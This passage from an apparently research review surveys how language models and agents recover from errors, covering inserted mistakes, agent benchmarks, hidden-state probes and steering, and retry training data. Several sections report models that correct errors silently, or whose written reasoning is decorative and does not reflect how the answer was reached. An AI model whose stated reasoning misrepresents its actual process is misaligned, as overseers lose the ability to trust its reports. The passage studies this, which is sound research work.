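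Li and Goyal found that a distraction did the most harm at the start of the trace, far more than after 20% of it. Models usually begin by restating the question, and an insertion at the start removes this reminder. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except AM-Thinking and LIMO. The insertion's position probably partly explains why Yang and colleagues' results differ from those of von Recum and colleagues, who usually left the opening of the trace in place.

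Recovery seems to depend much less on which model wrote the earlier reasoning than on the ability of the model that continues it. Von Recum and colleagues had three models continue one another's altered traces. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% to 99.3% of problems whichever model had written the trace, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered on only 65.3% to 67.5%. This is compatible with *Self-Correction Bench*, which varied whose turn the error appeared in, not who had written it.

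Some errors are also easier to notice than others. In one problem from *Fragile Thoughts*, the altered solution contains 40 − 7 = 89, which Gemini 3 Flash called a typo. By contrast, the wrong attempts in Yang and colleagues' study were complete arguments leading to a believable answer. But models don't always recover from obvious problems. In the same study, they easily recognised irrelevant passages and still followed them.

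Recovery is easier on problems that a model can reliably solve. In Li and Goyal's mathematics results, average recovery was 74.9% on the shared problems but about 54% on sets chosen separately for each model. Those sets included harder problems, and some that the model may not have solved every time. Von Recum and colleagues tested only problems that all their models had solved, so they left out many cases where a model lacks the knowledge to correct the error.

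No study varied all of these factors with the same models, so their relative importance is uncertain. The results are compatible if current models usually reject a single bad step in a problem they understand but often fail to recover when a long inserted passage has replaced the question or already reached a conclusion.

### Adding "wait" after an inserted error

Adding "Wait" helps more reliably after an inserted error than it did in the ordinary traces that Zhu and colleagues tested. In *Self-Correction Bench*, it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With "Wait", the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 averaged 90.2% accuracy across the three sets of errors, compared with 90.8% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

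In Yang and colleagues' study, the gains were smaller relative to the damage. When the inserted text was a wrong attempt or a full passage about a changed question, adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but only to about half of what the models achieved without an insertion. Telling the models in advance to look for and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

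A test needs correct steps as well as errors to show whether "Wait" also leads models to abandon correct work. Von Recum and colleagues' logic tests include correct steps written by another model, and adding "Wait" after them changed the recovery score by less than one point. The gain after wrong steps was also under one point, since models already recovered from most of them. The largest gain, 20.5 points, came after unrelated reasoning inserted early in the trace, so recovery there without "Wait" was at most 79.5%.

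### How past errors lead to new ones

The studies above mostly test whether a model can correct an error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined whether errors in the context make further errors more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning.

The task was to keep a running total. The model received a list of words, each with a number. Each turn gave the model a word from the list, and it had to add that word's number to the total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

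The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones to control how many were wrong. When the history was fully correct, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 had to come from context length. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long, correct history almost perfectly, but past errors still made them less accurate.

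This affects the earlier calculation, in which a model with a 2% chance of slipping was on track about 94% of the time. If past errors raised that chance to 6%, and the chance of getting back on track stayed at 30%, the model would be on track about 83% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.36). These numbers are only an illustration, since the running-total experiment did not measure recovery within a trace.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to produce a correct result instead of continuing the pattern in the context. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each new answer depend less on what came before. The researchers read the traces and found that they did not refer back to earlier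 answers.

The models may therefore have avoided the past errors without detecting or correcting them. The result also concerns wrong answers from earlier turns, so it doesn't show that a reasoning model is unaffected by errors in its current trace.

Other remedies worked less well. Asking models without a reasoning mode to think step by step did not remove the effect. Asking the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total helped at first, but the checks soon filled the context window. Removing older turns helped more, but removing them is practical only when the task doesn't depend on those turns.

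Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of agents' failed runs. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research and tool-use tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to do anything else.

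### What inserted errors cannot show

Inserted errors differ from a model's own mistakes, which often come from a gap in its knowledge or a misunderstanding of the problem. The same weakness can keep the model from noticing the mistake. Using only problems that the model can solve excludes many such mistakes.

*Self-Correction Bench* includes a small test of this difference. It showed each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in the user's message, errors that the model itself had made and left uncorrected. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, a far smaller share than for inserted errors. But the test leaves out any mistake the model had already corrected while writing, so these cases are unusually difficult and the result does not estimate how often models recover from their own errors. The paper gives the same warning about its 64.5% figure.

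Inserted text may also stand out for reasons other than being wrong. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step from another model, one model responded "Wait, actually, that's correct". In general, models expressed slightly more doubt after such steps. A sudden change of style can prompt a model to check its work, but this cue is absent when the model makes its own mistakes.

Making an inserted error look natural is difficult. Sinha and colleagues point out that changing only an answer leaves it in conflict with the reasoning before it, so a model may be reacting to the contradiction. Writing faulty reasoning to match the changed answer means choosing the type and position of the error, which can affect the result. A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model repaired the error, because it may have ignored the altered text.

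Yang and colleagues considered studying errors in unaltered traces, which would be closer to ordinary use, but found it too difficult to define and locate every mistake. A compromise is to cut a model's own failed traces at different points, have the model continue many times from each point, and measure how the success rate changes with how much of the trace was kept. The errors would then be the model's own, but someone would still have to find them to know which ones it had recovered from.

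## Recovery by agents working with tools and screens

An agent runs commands, edits files or taps on a screen, and reads the results. After a mistake such as deleting the wrong file, it has to repair what it changed as well as correct its reasoning. But it also gets outside evidence that a model solving a mathematics problem lacks, because a failed command often produces an error message.

### What an agent can undo

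*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the state of the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting text, but it can restore the outside world only in part. The paper calls an action reversible if one other action returns the world exactly to its earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) cites the definition from classical planning, which allows a sequence of actions to do this.

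According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a full record of that state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. Exact restoration also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, so deleting a message that people have already read does not count.

Undoing a mistake can also cause a new one. In one test, someone else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

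Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can use. They put 203 outside the safest class, tools that only read information, and 115 of those in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and changed 73, mostly to a less recoverable class. Still, irreversible actions are clearly common enough to matter. They correspond to the permanent errors in the earlier calculation, where most long runs eventually failed when one in ten slips was unrecoverable.

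When the damage is reversible, returning to an earlier state can work better than repairing it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that saves an agent's context and files together at each step. A stuck agent can return to an earlier point with a note about what it tried. On 82 engineering assignments, this worked better than carrying on, restarting with notes or having a safety checker block risky actions. The result held for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and progress levelled off earliest when agents carried on. However, agents learned from the test which requirement they had failed, so they did not have to notice the failure themselves. The system also restores only files in the agent's workspace and cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service.

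### When the software reports an error

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* classified about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs recovered from 95.0% of their errors, which Snorkel AI takes as evidence that recovery matters more than avoiding errors. But a high rate is expected, because a run can hardly succeed if it leaves a serious error unrepaired. The error counts are more informative because they show that successful runs were far from error-free, with 2.09 errors per task compared with 2.71 in failed runs.

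An agent that sees an error message may still fail to correct its mistake. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, collected 191 histories containing a failed tool call, 100 from a base model and 91 from the same model after reinforcement learning. Both models then continued every history with one action. The trained model corrected the call in 41.4% of cases and the base model in 27.2%. In one example, the trained model removed an argument that the tool did not support, while the base model repeated the error.

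This test counts only the next action. An agent that first looked up how the tool works would fail the test, while one that fixed the call could pass the test and still fail the task. The researchers measured final success in two other settings, a navigation game on a grid and a programming task with several attempts. They made a bad move in the game or damaged the program, then let both models continue. In the game, the trained model succeeded 51.3% of the time and the base model 38.6%. In programming, the rates were 38.5% for the trained model and 22.9% for the base model.

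Much of the model's gain from training seems to be in recovering from errors. After an error, its next action was better than the base model's in 65.7% of cases in the game and 67.3% in programming. At ordinary points in a run, it was better in only 42.8% and 46.8% of cases, so the training did not improve the model's actions in general.

Recovery also takes extra turns. With all ten turns in programming, the trained model solved 59.0% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the base model. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model solved 29.2% and the base model 34.0%. Zhu and colleagues warn that this is a particular concern for irreversible actions, such as financial or database operations, where an agent may not get a second chance.

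### Starting from another agent's failed run

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by Letta, a company that builds agents, presents a test in which agents continue from another model's failed attempt. Letta had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and kept the failed runs. Each tested model then started with the files and other changes that a failed run had left behind, and with a record of the actions that had produced them.

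The five models averaged 11.2% in recovery, compared with 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery despite a clean-start score of 20.2%. The model with the lowest clean-start score, o4-mini, recovered much better than GPT-4.1. *Recovery-Bench* concludes that recovery is a distinct aspect of performance.

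The average may have dropped partly because the tasks were harder, since the benchmark includes only tasks that gpt-4o-mini failed. That would not explain why models did worse when they were given more of the history. They did worse with only the altered files than from a clean start, worse again with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list. The record of what went wrong seems to have misled them rather than helped them find the damage. Similarly, in the running-total experiment, earlier wrong answers made new ones more likely.

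### Before and after the first wrong action

A wrong tap on a screen often produces no error message, so the agent has to notice for itself that the app has opened the wrong page. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents notice an error separately from whether they repair it. They replayed real mistakes by desktop agents and let other agents take over one, three or five steps later. A language model judged whether the new agent recognised the error straight away.

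| Agent | Success after correct steps | One step after error | Five steps after error | Recognised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 55.8% | 44.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 33.5% | 65.4% |

Jedi-7B is a small model that turns GPT-5.1's plans into actions on the screen. Bu and colleagues cite the first two rows as evidence that noticing an error is not enough to recover from it, but GPT-5.1 alone also did badly after correct steps. Five steps after an error, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its usual success rate both with and without Jedi-7B, so the difference between the two versions mostly reflects how well they operate a computer. All three agents did worse the longer the error had gone uncorrected.

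Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, applied a similar method to phones. They located the first wrong action in a run and restored the phone to its state just before or just after it. A new agent then took over with a neutral description of the earlier steps, without being told that there had been an error. Human experts checked 80 cases, and a language model located the errors in another 312 with about 91% precision.

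Comparing the two starting points shows how much the error itself affects the success rate. On the larger set, GUI-Owl-7B, a model specialised for operating screens, succeeded in 40.4% of cases when it started just before the error and 27.2% when it started just after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell less, from 62.2% to 58.3%, while the newer Gemini Flash 3.8 did slightly better after the error, with 61.5% compared with 58.3% before it. A single wrong tap therefore has little effect on some current models, which fail about 40% of these tasks from either starting point.

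The best kind of help depended on when the error occurred. For errors in the first three steps, starting the agent just before the error raised average success by 8.8 percentage points. For errors after seven or more steps, the gain was only 3.4 points. When the error was left in place, supplying the first action from a successful recovery rather than a failed one made almost no difference early in a run but added 5.9 points late in one.

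### Why reasoning helps some agents and hurts others

Written reasoning did not reliably help agents recover. On the 312 cases, turning it on lowered Gemini Flash 3.0's success after an error from 46.8% to 39.7% but raised GPT-5.6 Terra's from 32.1% to 42.6%. Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to training, arguing that reasoning helps if the model learned it through reinforcement learning on screen tasks, but that reasoning learned in other areas may not transfer.

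Their full results only partly support this. The next table compares models with and without reasoning on the same tasks, both from a clean start and after an error.

| Model | Clean start, without → with reasoning | After error, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.5% → 23.1% | 32.4% → 21.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% → 29.8% | 29.5% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.2% → 26.0% | 34.0% → 21.2% |
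| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.7% → 50.0% | 28.2% → 37.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% → 51.0% | 44.2% → 40.1% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 62.5% → 67.3% | 36.2% → 44.6% |

The paper gives GUI-Owl-1.5-32B as one of two examples of the right kind of training, but the smaller model in the same family got worse with reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B, which the paper classes as general-purpose, got better. In all six models, reasoning changed recovery in the same direction as it changed success from a clean start. Reasoning therefore seems to affect how well a model operates a phone, whether or not there is an error to repair. Training on screen tasks may still explain why some models benefit, but six models are too few to tell.

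### Faults that give no error message

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair software that runs normally but gives bad results. One agent put bugs into 22 machine-learning projects, and other agents had to find and fix them. A full repair meant regaining at least 99% of the original score and properly fixing every bug that affected the score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of full repair, both with one bug and with about 50.

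| Bugs per project | Full repair by Opus 5.5 | Average share of original score regained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 92.2% |
| About 50 | 9.1% | 77.8% |

Some decline is inevitable because every bug has to be fixed. But if Opus 5.5 had fixed each bug independently at its one-bug rate, it would have fully repaired about 79% of the projects with five bugs and 63% of those with ten. The actual rates may be lower partly because a good score can return while bugs remain, so the agent has little sign that anything is still wrong.

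Bugs were harder to fix when the agent could not see their effects. Agents could check their results on validation data, but the final score came from separate test data. In one project, an indexing mistake left the validation score at 0.953 while the test score fell to 0.017. Every model that Wu and colleagues examined bug by bug fixed silent bugs like this one less often than bugs that lowered the validation score. The agents also knew that their job was debugging, whereas in ordinary work they would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

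### Own mistakes and inherited ones

*Recovery-Bench* and *BuggyMLE* measure how well agents repair faults they did not cause. An agent's own mistakes might be easier for it to repair because it already has the original plan, or harder because it still relies on the assumption that caused them.

*AndroidFlux* allows a small comparison between how agents recover from their own errors and from other agents' errors. Six agents made the errors in 65 of the human-checked cases, and each agent then continued from all 65. The reported rates imply that agents recovered from their own errors in 16 of the 65 cases. When the other five agents took over the same cases, they recovered in an average of 16.6. This is similar to the earlier finding for traces, where recovery depended more on which model continued than on which had written the text.

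The comparison only partly recreates an agent's own mistake, because the neutral description leaves out the reasoning that led the agent to the wrong action. The tool-call study kept the original histories, about half from each model, but reports only a combined correction rate.

The kind of error affected recovery more clearly than who had made it. Lim and colleagues found that errors from agents that mostly chose a wrong route were harder to recover from than errors from agents that more often carried out a sound plan badly. An agent can correct a mistyped value by retyping it, but to leave a wrong route it must first realise that its plan is wrong. Bu and colleagues also found that agents on desktop computers recovered less often from errors in planning or in judging their progress than from slips in carrying out an action.

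## Error signals inside the model and unannounced corrections

An agent that carries on after a wrong tap may have missed the mistake, or may have detected it but not acted on it. Its written reasoning often can't show which. With open models, researchers can also look for a sign of the error in the numbers the model computes as it writes.

### Reading errors from hidden states

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these hidden states. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability, here the probability that the trace ends in a wrong answer. Training the probe does not change the model.

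Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on nine open models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.95. The models' stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

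The probe scored 0.95 when it read the hidden state at the end of each trace and 0.79 when it was limited to the first step. The paper compares the 0.95 with 0.59 for a text-only classifier, but that classifier read only the first step, so 0.79 is the fairer comparison. The hidden state also reflects the question, which the text classifier was not given, so the probe may partly be detecting hard problems.

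To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong attempts averaged an error score of 0.48, and its right ones 0.28. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the differences for the four models in this test correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. The probes therefore seem to detect something beyond difficulty, but much less than an AUROC of 0.95 suggests. For the one reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, right attempts had the higher average error score, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

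A length limit may also have helped the probes. The models could write at most 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the test. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest AUROC, 0.98, but solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 65% for the 14B version. If many of its traces were cut off before an answer, a probe reading the last token could easily identify them.

A better text classifier closes most of the gap with a hidden-state probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that used eleven features of the reasoning trace, such as how often it contained backtracking sentences and where the answer appeared. The classifier scored 0.78 and 0.77 on two Qwen3 reasoning models, compared with 0.81 on both for the probe.

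Repair also requires finding the error. Subhnil and colleagues had the models continue from many points in each wrong trace, and looked for the step after which almost no continuation reached the right answer. None of their individual probes located this step better than a rule that guessed from the trace's length. They suspect that their labels, based on only 4 to 16 continuations per point, were too noisy for a probe to do better. The probe that predicted wrong answers missed 81% of the larger model's wrong traces that had such a step, but only 47% of the wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered.

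Errors are much easier to detect when a researcher has planted them. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) put wrong results into the earlier turns of arithmetic problems, and probes on small models detected them with AUROCs above 0.98. The same probes were close to chance (0.47 to 0.53) at predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer. Detecting an error in the hidden states therefore does little to help predict whether the model will recover.

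### Attempts to turn the signal into repairs

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using their probe to improve answers. The most direct was steering, which means changing the hidden states while the model writes. If *h* is the hidden state and *w* is the probe's error direction scaled to length 1, the steered state is

*h* − α(*h* · *w*)*w*

Setting α to 1 removes the component along the error direction, while setting it to 8 reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. Across two models and five values of α, accuracy changed by −6 to +4 percentage points, with no consistent pattern.

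They also had the models solve each problem 12 times and kept the solution with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. For Qwen2.5-7B, this method did slightly worse than a random choice. This fits the weak results on attempts at the same problem. A probe that mainly recognises hard problems can have a high AUROC but still be little help in choosing between solutions to one problem.

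The revision test points to a different obstacle, which is the models' difficulty in fixing errors. Asking them to revise every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. When they revised only wrong answers, accuracy rose from 60% to 61% for one model and from 70% to 71% for the other. They fixed about 3% of their wrong answers, so even a perfect error detector would hardly have helped them.

Finally, the researchers copied hidden states from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the copied and original states in equal parts lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 0%. This is weak evidence about the error signal, because blending also changes everything else in the hidden state. Subtracting only the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a test of 15 problems, in which case the model solved only two more.

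The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning it indicates an error but does not help correct it. Only the steering and copying tests are relevant to that claim. The other two tests show that the probe worked poorly for choosing solutions and that the models rarely repaired their mistakes.

### Steering that changed recovery

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports a different result for Qwen3-4B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In its main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers started the model's reasoning with a calculation that included the error 3 + 4 = 6. The model continued from there and reached $20 at the end of its reasoning. It then wrote 3 + 4 = 7 in its response to the user and gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning the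 mistake.

To find a direction associated with this behaviour, the researchers recorded hidden states while the models wrote such responses. They subtracted the average hidden state for ordinary runs, where both the reasoning and the answer were right, and called the difference the critique vector. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on grade-school problems with an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. The vector also made all four models somewhat better at finding errors in other solutions.

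Informal experiments on another 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. The experimenter changed a number in the middle of each trace and computed the average difference in hidden state between the altered and unaltered versions. Holding the hidden state high along that direction made the model correct mistakes that did not exist, while holding it low made the model ignore real ones. In one unaltered trace, the signal was strong at an error that the model never corrected. These were selected examples, not measured rates. The experimenter also kept only the 44% of altered traces that made the model clearly more likely to write a word such as "wait", so the direction may reflect the start of a correction more than the error itself.

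*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes another direction, found in a base model, that makes the corresponding reasoning model backtrack more. This direction does not fully explain backtracking, so more than one seems to be involved.

### Whether the findings conflict

The papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The critique vector worked best on slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in problems the models could usually solve, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested the models' own mistakes on harder problems. If steering makes a model more likely to check its work, it will help only when checking can produce the right value.

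The critique vector also had little effect on ordinary problems. Adding it changed accuracy on MATH500 by −0.2 to +1.4 points and raised the number of problems solved on each 30-problem AIME by at most two. These effects are no larger than those Yuan and colleagues counted as failures.

The two directions also measure different things. Yuan and colleagues used the weights that best separated wrong traces from right ones, and a feature can predict an outcome without influencing it. The critique vector comes from responses in which the model was already writing the corrected calculation, which may explain why adding it encourages correction. In the same paper, a probe could separate recovered from unrecovered answers with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, while Goel and colleagues' probes could not predict failure. This may be because the first probe was applied while the model was making the correction,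 whereas Goel and colleagues' probes had to predict whether it would make one.

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) comes closer to directly testing whether an internal signal influences how models correct their own errors. It looked at wrong answers that models had proposed themselves, on problems where they had also found the right answer in the same attempt or another one. Steering the models towards lower confidence slightly increased recovery, and steering them towards higher confidence reduced it. This suggests that the signal can influence correction, but only a little, even when the model is able to find the right answer.

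### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Even before reasoning models existed, language models gave right answers after wrong reasoning. Yee and colleagues took a model's correct solutions to word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Three annotators then sorted the continuations that reached the right answer by hand. The table gives the results for GSM8K when the researchers added 1 or 101 to the number.

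| Model | Added to the number | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

GPT-4, Claude and Llama all recovered more often from the larger error. GPT-4's additional recoveries were faithful, whereas Claude's and Llama's were mostly unfaithful. Scrambling ten characters in an earlier part of the solution raised Claude's recovery rate from 70% to 99%, and almost all of the increase was unfaithful. A prompt to notice and fix mistakes had a smaller effect on total recovery but raised Claude's faithful recoveries from 3% to 16%. Yee and colleagues conclude that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from distinct mechanisms. The two kinds of recovery responded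 differently to these changes, which supports the conclusion, but the researchers did not look inside the models.

Annotators labeled a recovery faithful if the model acknowledged the error, but also if it redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after the error, even if it never said that anything was wrong. The unfaithful column therefore understates how often corrections were unannounced.

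An unannounced correction can also be incomplete. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's amount from $125 to $123 in two places. GPT-4 calculated Daisy's amount as $173 from the wrong figure, then added $100, $125 and $173 to get $398. It had corrected Samantha's amount without comment but left Daisy's wrong, so it missed the right total of $400. On GSM8K, GPT-4 recovered from 79% of calculation errors that appeared once, but only 26% of those that, like this one, appeared twice.

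### Telling repair from a fresh solution

In the duck problem, the model may have detected the error in its reasoning, or it may have solved the problem again without using that reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* changed the test to try to distinguish these explanations. The table shows how often the model reached the right final answer after wrong reasoning on GSM8K problems with an inserted error.

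| Model | Standard test | Reasoning ends right after the error | Question hidden | Response begins "Based on my thinking above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 81% | 12% | 12% |
| R1-distilled 8B | 55% | 67% | 41% | 32% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 77% | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 74% | 80% | 67% | 63% |

Ending the reasoning right after the error does little to distinguish between the explanations, because the model still has the question and can solve it from the beginning in its response. The high rates mainly show that the models did not need the rest of the trace for these problems.

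Hiding the question is more informative, because the model then has to get the problem from the trace. The distilled models still gave the right answer in 41% to 67% of cases, so they were using the trace. Memorized answers are also unlikely to explain this result, since these models recovered about 70% of the time on newly written problems in the standard test. But in the printed example, the trace repeats the numbers 3 and 4, so the model could add them again without detecting that 6 was wrong. A stricter test would state only the wrong total.

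The opening "Based on my thinking above" lowered the rate by 11 to 24 points for the distilled models, so some of their apparent repairs seem to depend on not following the trace closely. The paper instead emphasises that many recoveries remained, which suggests this does not explain them all.

Other models rely heavily on the end of a trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave models correct steps followed by a wrong answer. The models mostly repeated that answer, even though they could often work out the right one from the steps. If a test alters a step but leaves the original answer at the end, a model can therefore give the right answer by copying it, without repairing the error. Yee and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting everything after the error.

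### What a reader can infer from a trace

When a trace ends with $20 but the response gives $18, a reader can't tell whether the model used the trace and corrected its result or produced the answer independently. In the second case the trace is decorative, meaning it looks like the source of the answer but had little effect on it.

Decorative reasoning can occur without any visible mismatch. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated how much each step affects a model's answer and found that many steps have very little effect, often mixed in with ones that matter. This kind of test does not fully separate decorative steps from silently repaired errors, because a repaired error may also have little effect on the answer.

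*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes an experimental model that received a made-up problem about the bones of bass and sharks. Its trace assigned zero to canned peas and chicken wings, but its answer, 11, was correct. The trace had nothing to do with the problem, so the model could not have reached the answer by repairing it.

An answer can therefore be right even when the trace contains an error, so a correct answer is not good evidence that the trace is sound. In the duck problem, a reader can still check the answer because the response contains its own complete calculation. In a case like Samantha's $125, the reader would have to compare each number with its earlier uses to find the change.

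*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* found that when no errors were inserted into the reasoning, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. That share is low partly because the models' reasoning was usually right. On GSM8K, 5% to 11% of the traces that ended in a wrong conclusion were followed by a right answer, though grading errors could account for some of these. The count also misses any unannounced correction made earlier in the trace, because it compares only the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer.

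## Teaching recovery by imitation

The most direct way to teach recovery is to show a model examples of it. In imitation learning, training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token in an example. If the examples contain mistakes and their corrections, the model can learn to write the mistakes as well as the corrections.

Developers use masking to prevent this. Let *P*ₜ be the probability that the model gives to token *t* of an example, having read the problem and all the earlier tokens. The loss is

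−(*m*₁ log *P*₁ + *m*₂ log *P*₂ + … + *m*ₙ log *P*ₙ)

where *m*ₜ is 0 for the tokens of the mistake and 1 for all others. Without masking, every *m*ₜ is 1. The model still reads a masked mistake, because the later tokens depend on it, but gets no reward for predicting it.

In the earlier problem about notebooks and pens, a training example might read "The pens cost 5 × 2 = 12. No, 5 × 2 = 10." With the first sentence masked, training raises the probability of the correction after the wrong calculation. A solution without mistakes can't teach this, since it never shows what to do after writing 12.

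### Retry data in pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch, so they controlled every mistake in the training data. They used a program to generate word problems with step-by-step solutions. The arithmetic was easy, but computing the quantities in a workable order was hard. The usual mistake was to start on a quantity before computing the ones it depends on.

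Ye and colleagues inserted mistakes of this kind to create what they call retry data. Before each step, with a fixed probability called the retry rate, the program inserted the name of a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a special BACK token. In one example, the solution starts to define the school daypacks in each film studio, which depend on the messenger backpacks. After a BACK token, it computes the messenger backpacks instead. Several mistakes could occur in a row, so a retry rate of 0.5 means an average of one mistake per step.

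All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those given retry data trained on fewer problems. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. In one set, training problems needed up to 15 operations and the hardest test problems needed 23. On those hardest problems, accuracy rose from 78% with error-free data to 94% with a retry rate of 0.5. Across all tests, average accuracy rose from 91.8% to 97.5%.

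Masking the mistakes made almost no difference, giving 97.7% instead of 97.5%. Ye and colleagues explain this by considering a step with two right continuations and eight wrong ones. If half the examples go wrong there, each right continuation appears in 25% of them and each wrong one in about 6%. A model that picks the likeliest continuation will therefore choose a right one. The explanation holds only if the mistakes are varied. If the examples always made the same mistake at that step, that mistake would be more common than either right continuation, and masking might matter.

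The trained models rarely used the BACK token. At a retry rate of 0.2, they wrote fewer than 0.3 per problem, yet their accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose by 10 to 14 points. If about half of those retries fixed a real mistake, they could account for the whole gain, but we can't tell from the count whether they did. The models may also have learned to make fewer mistakes, because the BACK tokens mark which quantities are not ready.

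Detecting mistakes and trying again helped much less. The researchers trained a probe on a model that had seen only error-free data, deleted each step the probe flagged, and let the model write another. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 78% to only 80%. The probe was 99% accurate overall but caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. With a perfect detector, accuracy rose much more, so the missed mistakes seem to have been a large part of the problem.

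### When retry data comes after pretraining

Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned models on retry data after pretraining them on error-free solutions. They mainly used LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. The table gives average accuracy across all tests at a retry rate of 0.2.

| Training | Mistakes not masked | Mistakes masked |
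|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on error-free data only | 91.8% | – |
| Pretraining on retry data | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA with the smallest matrices | 85.2% | 90.5% |
| Error-free pretraining, then LoRA with the largest matrices | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Error-free pretraining, then fine-tuning of all weights | 96.9% | 96.9% |

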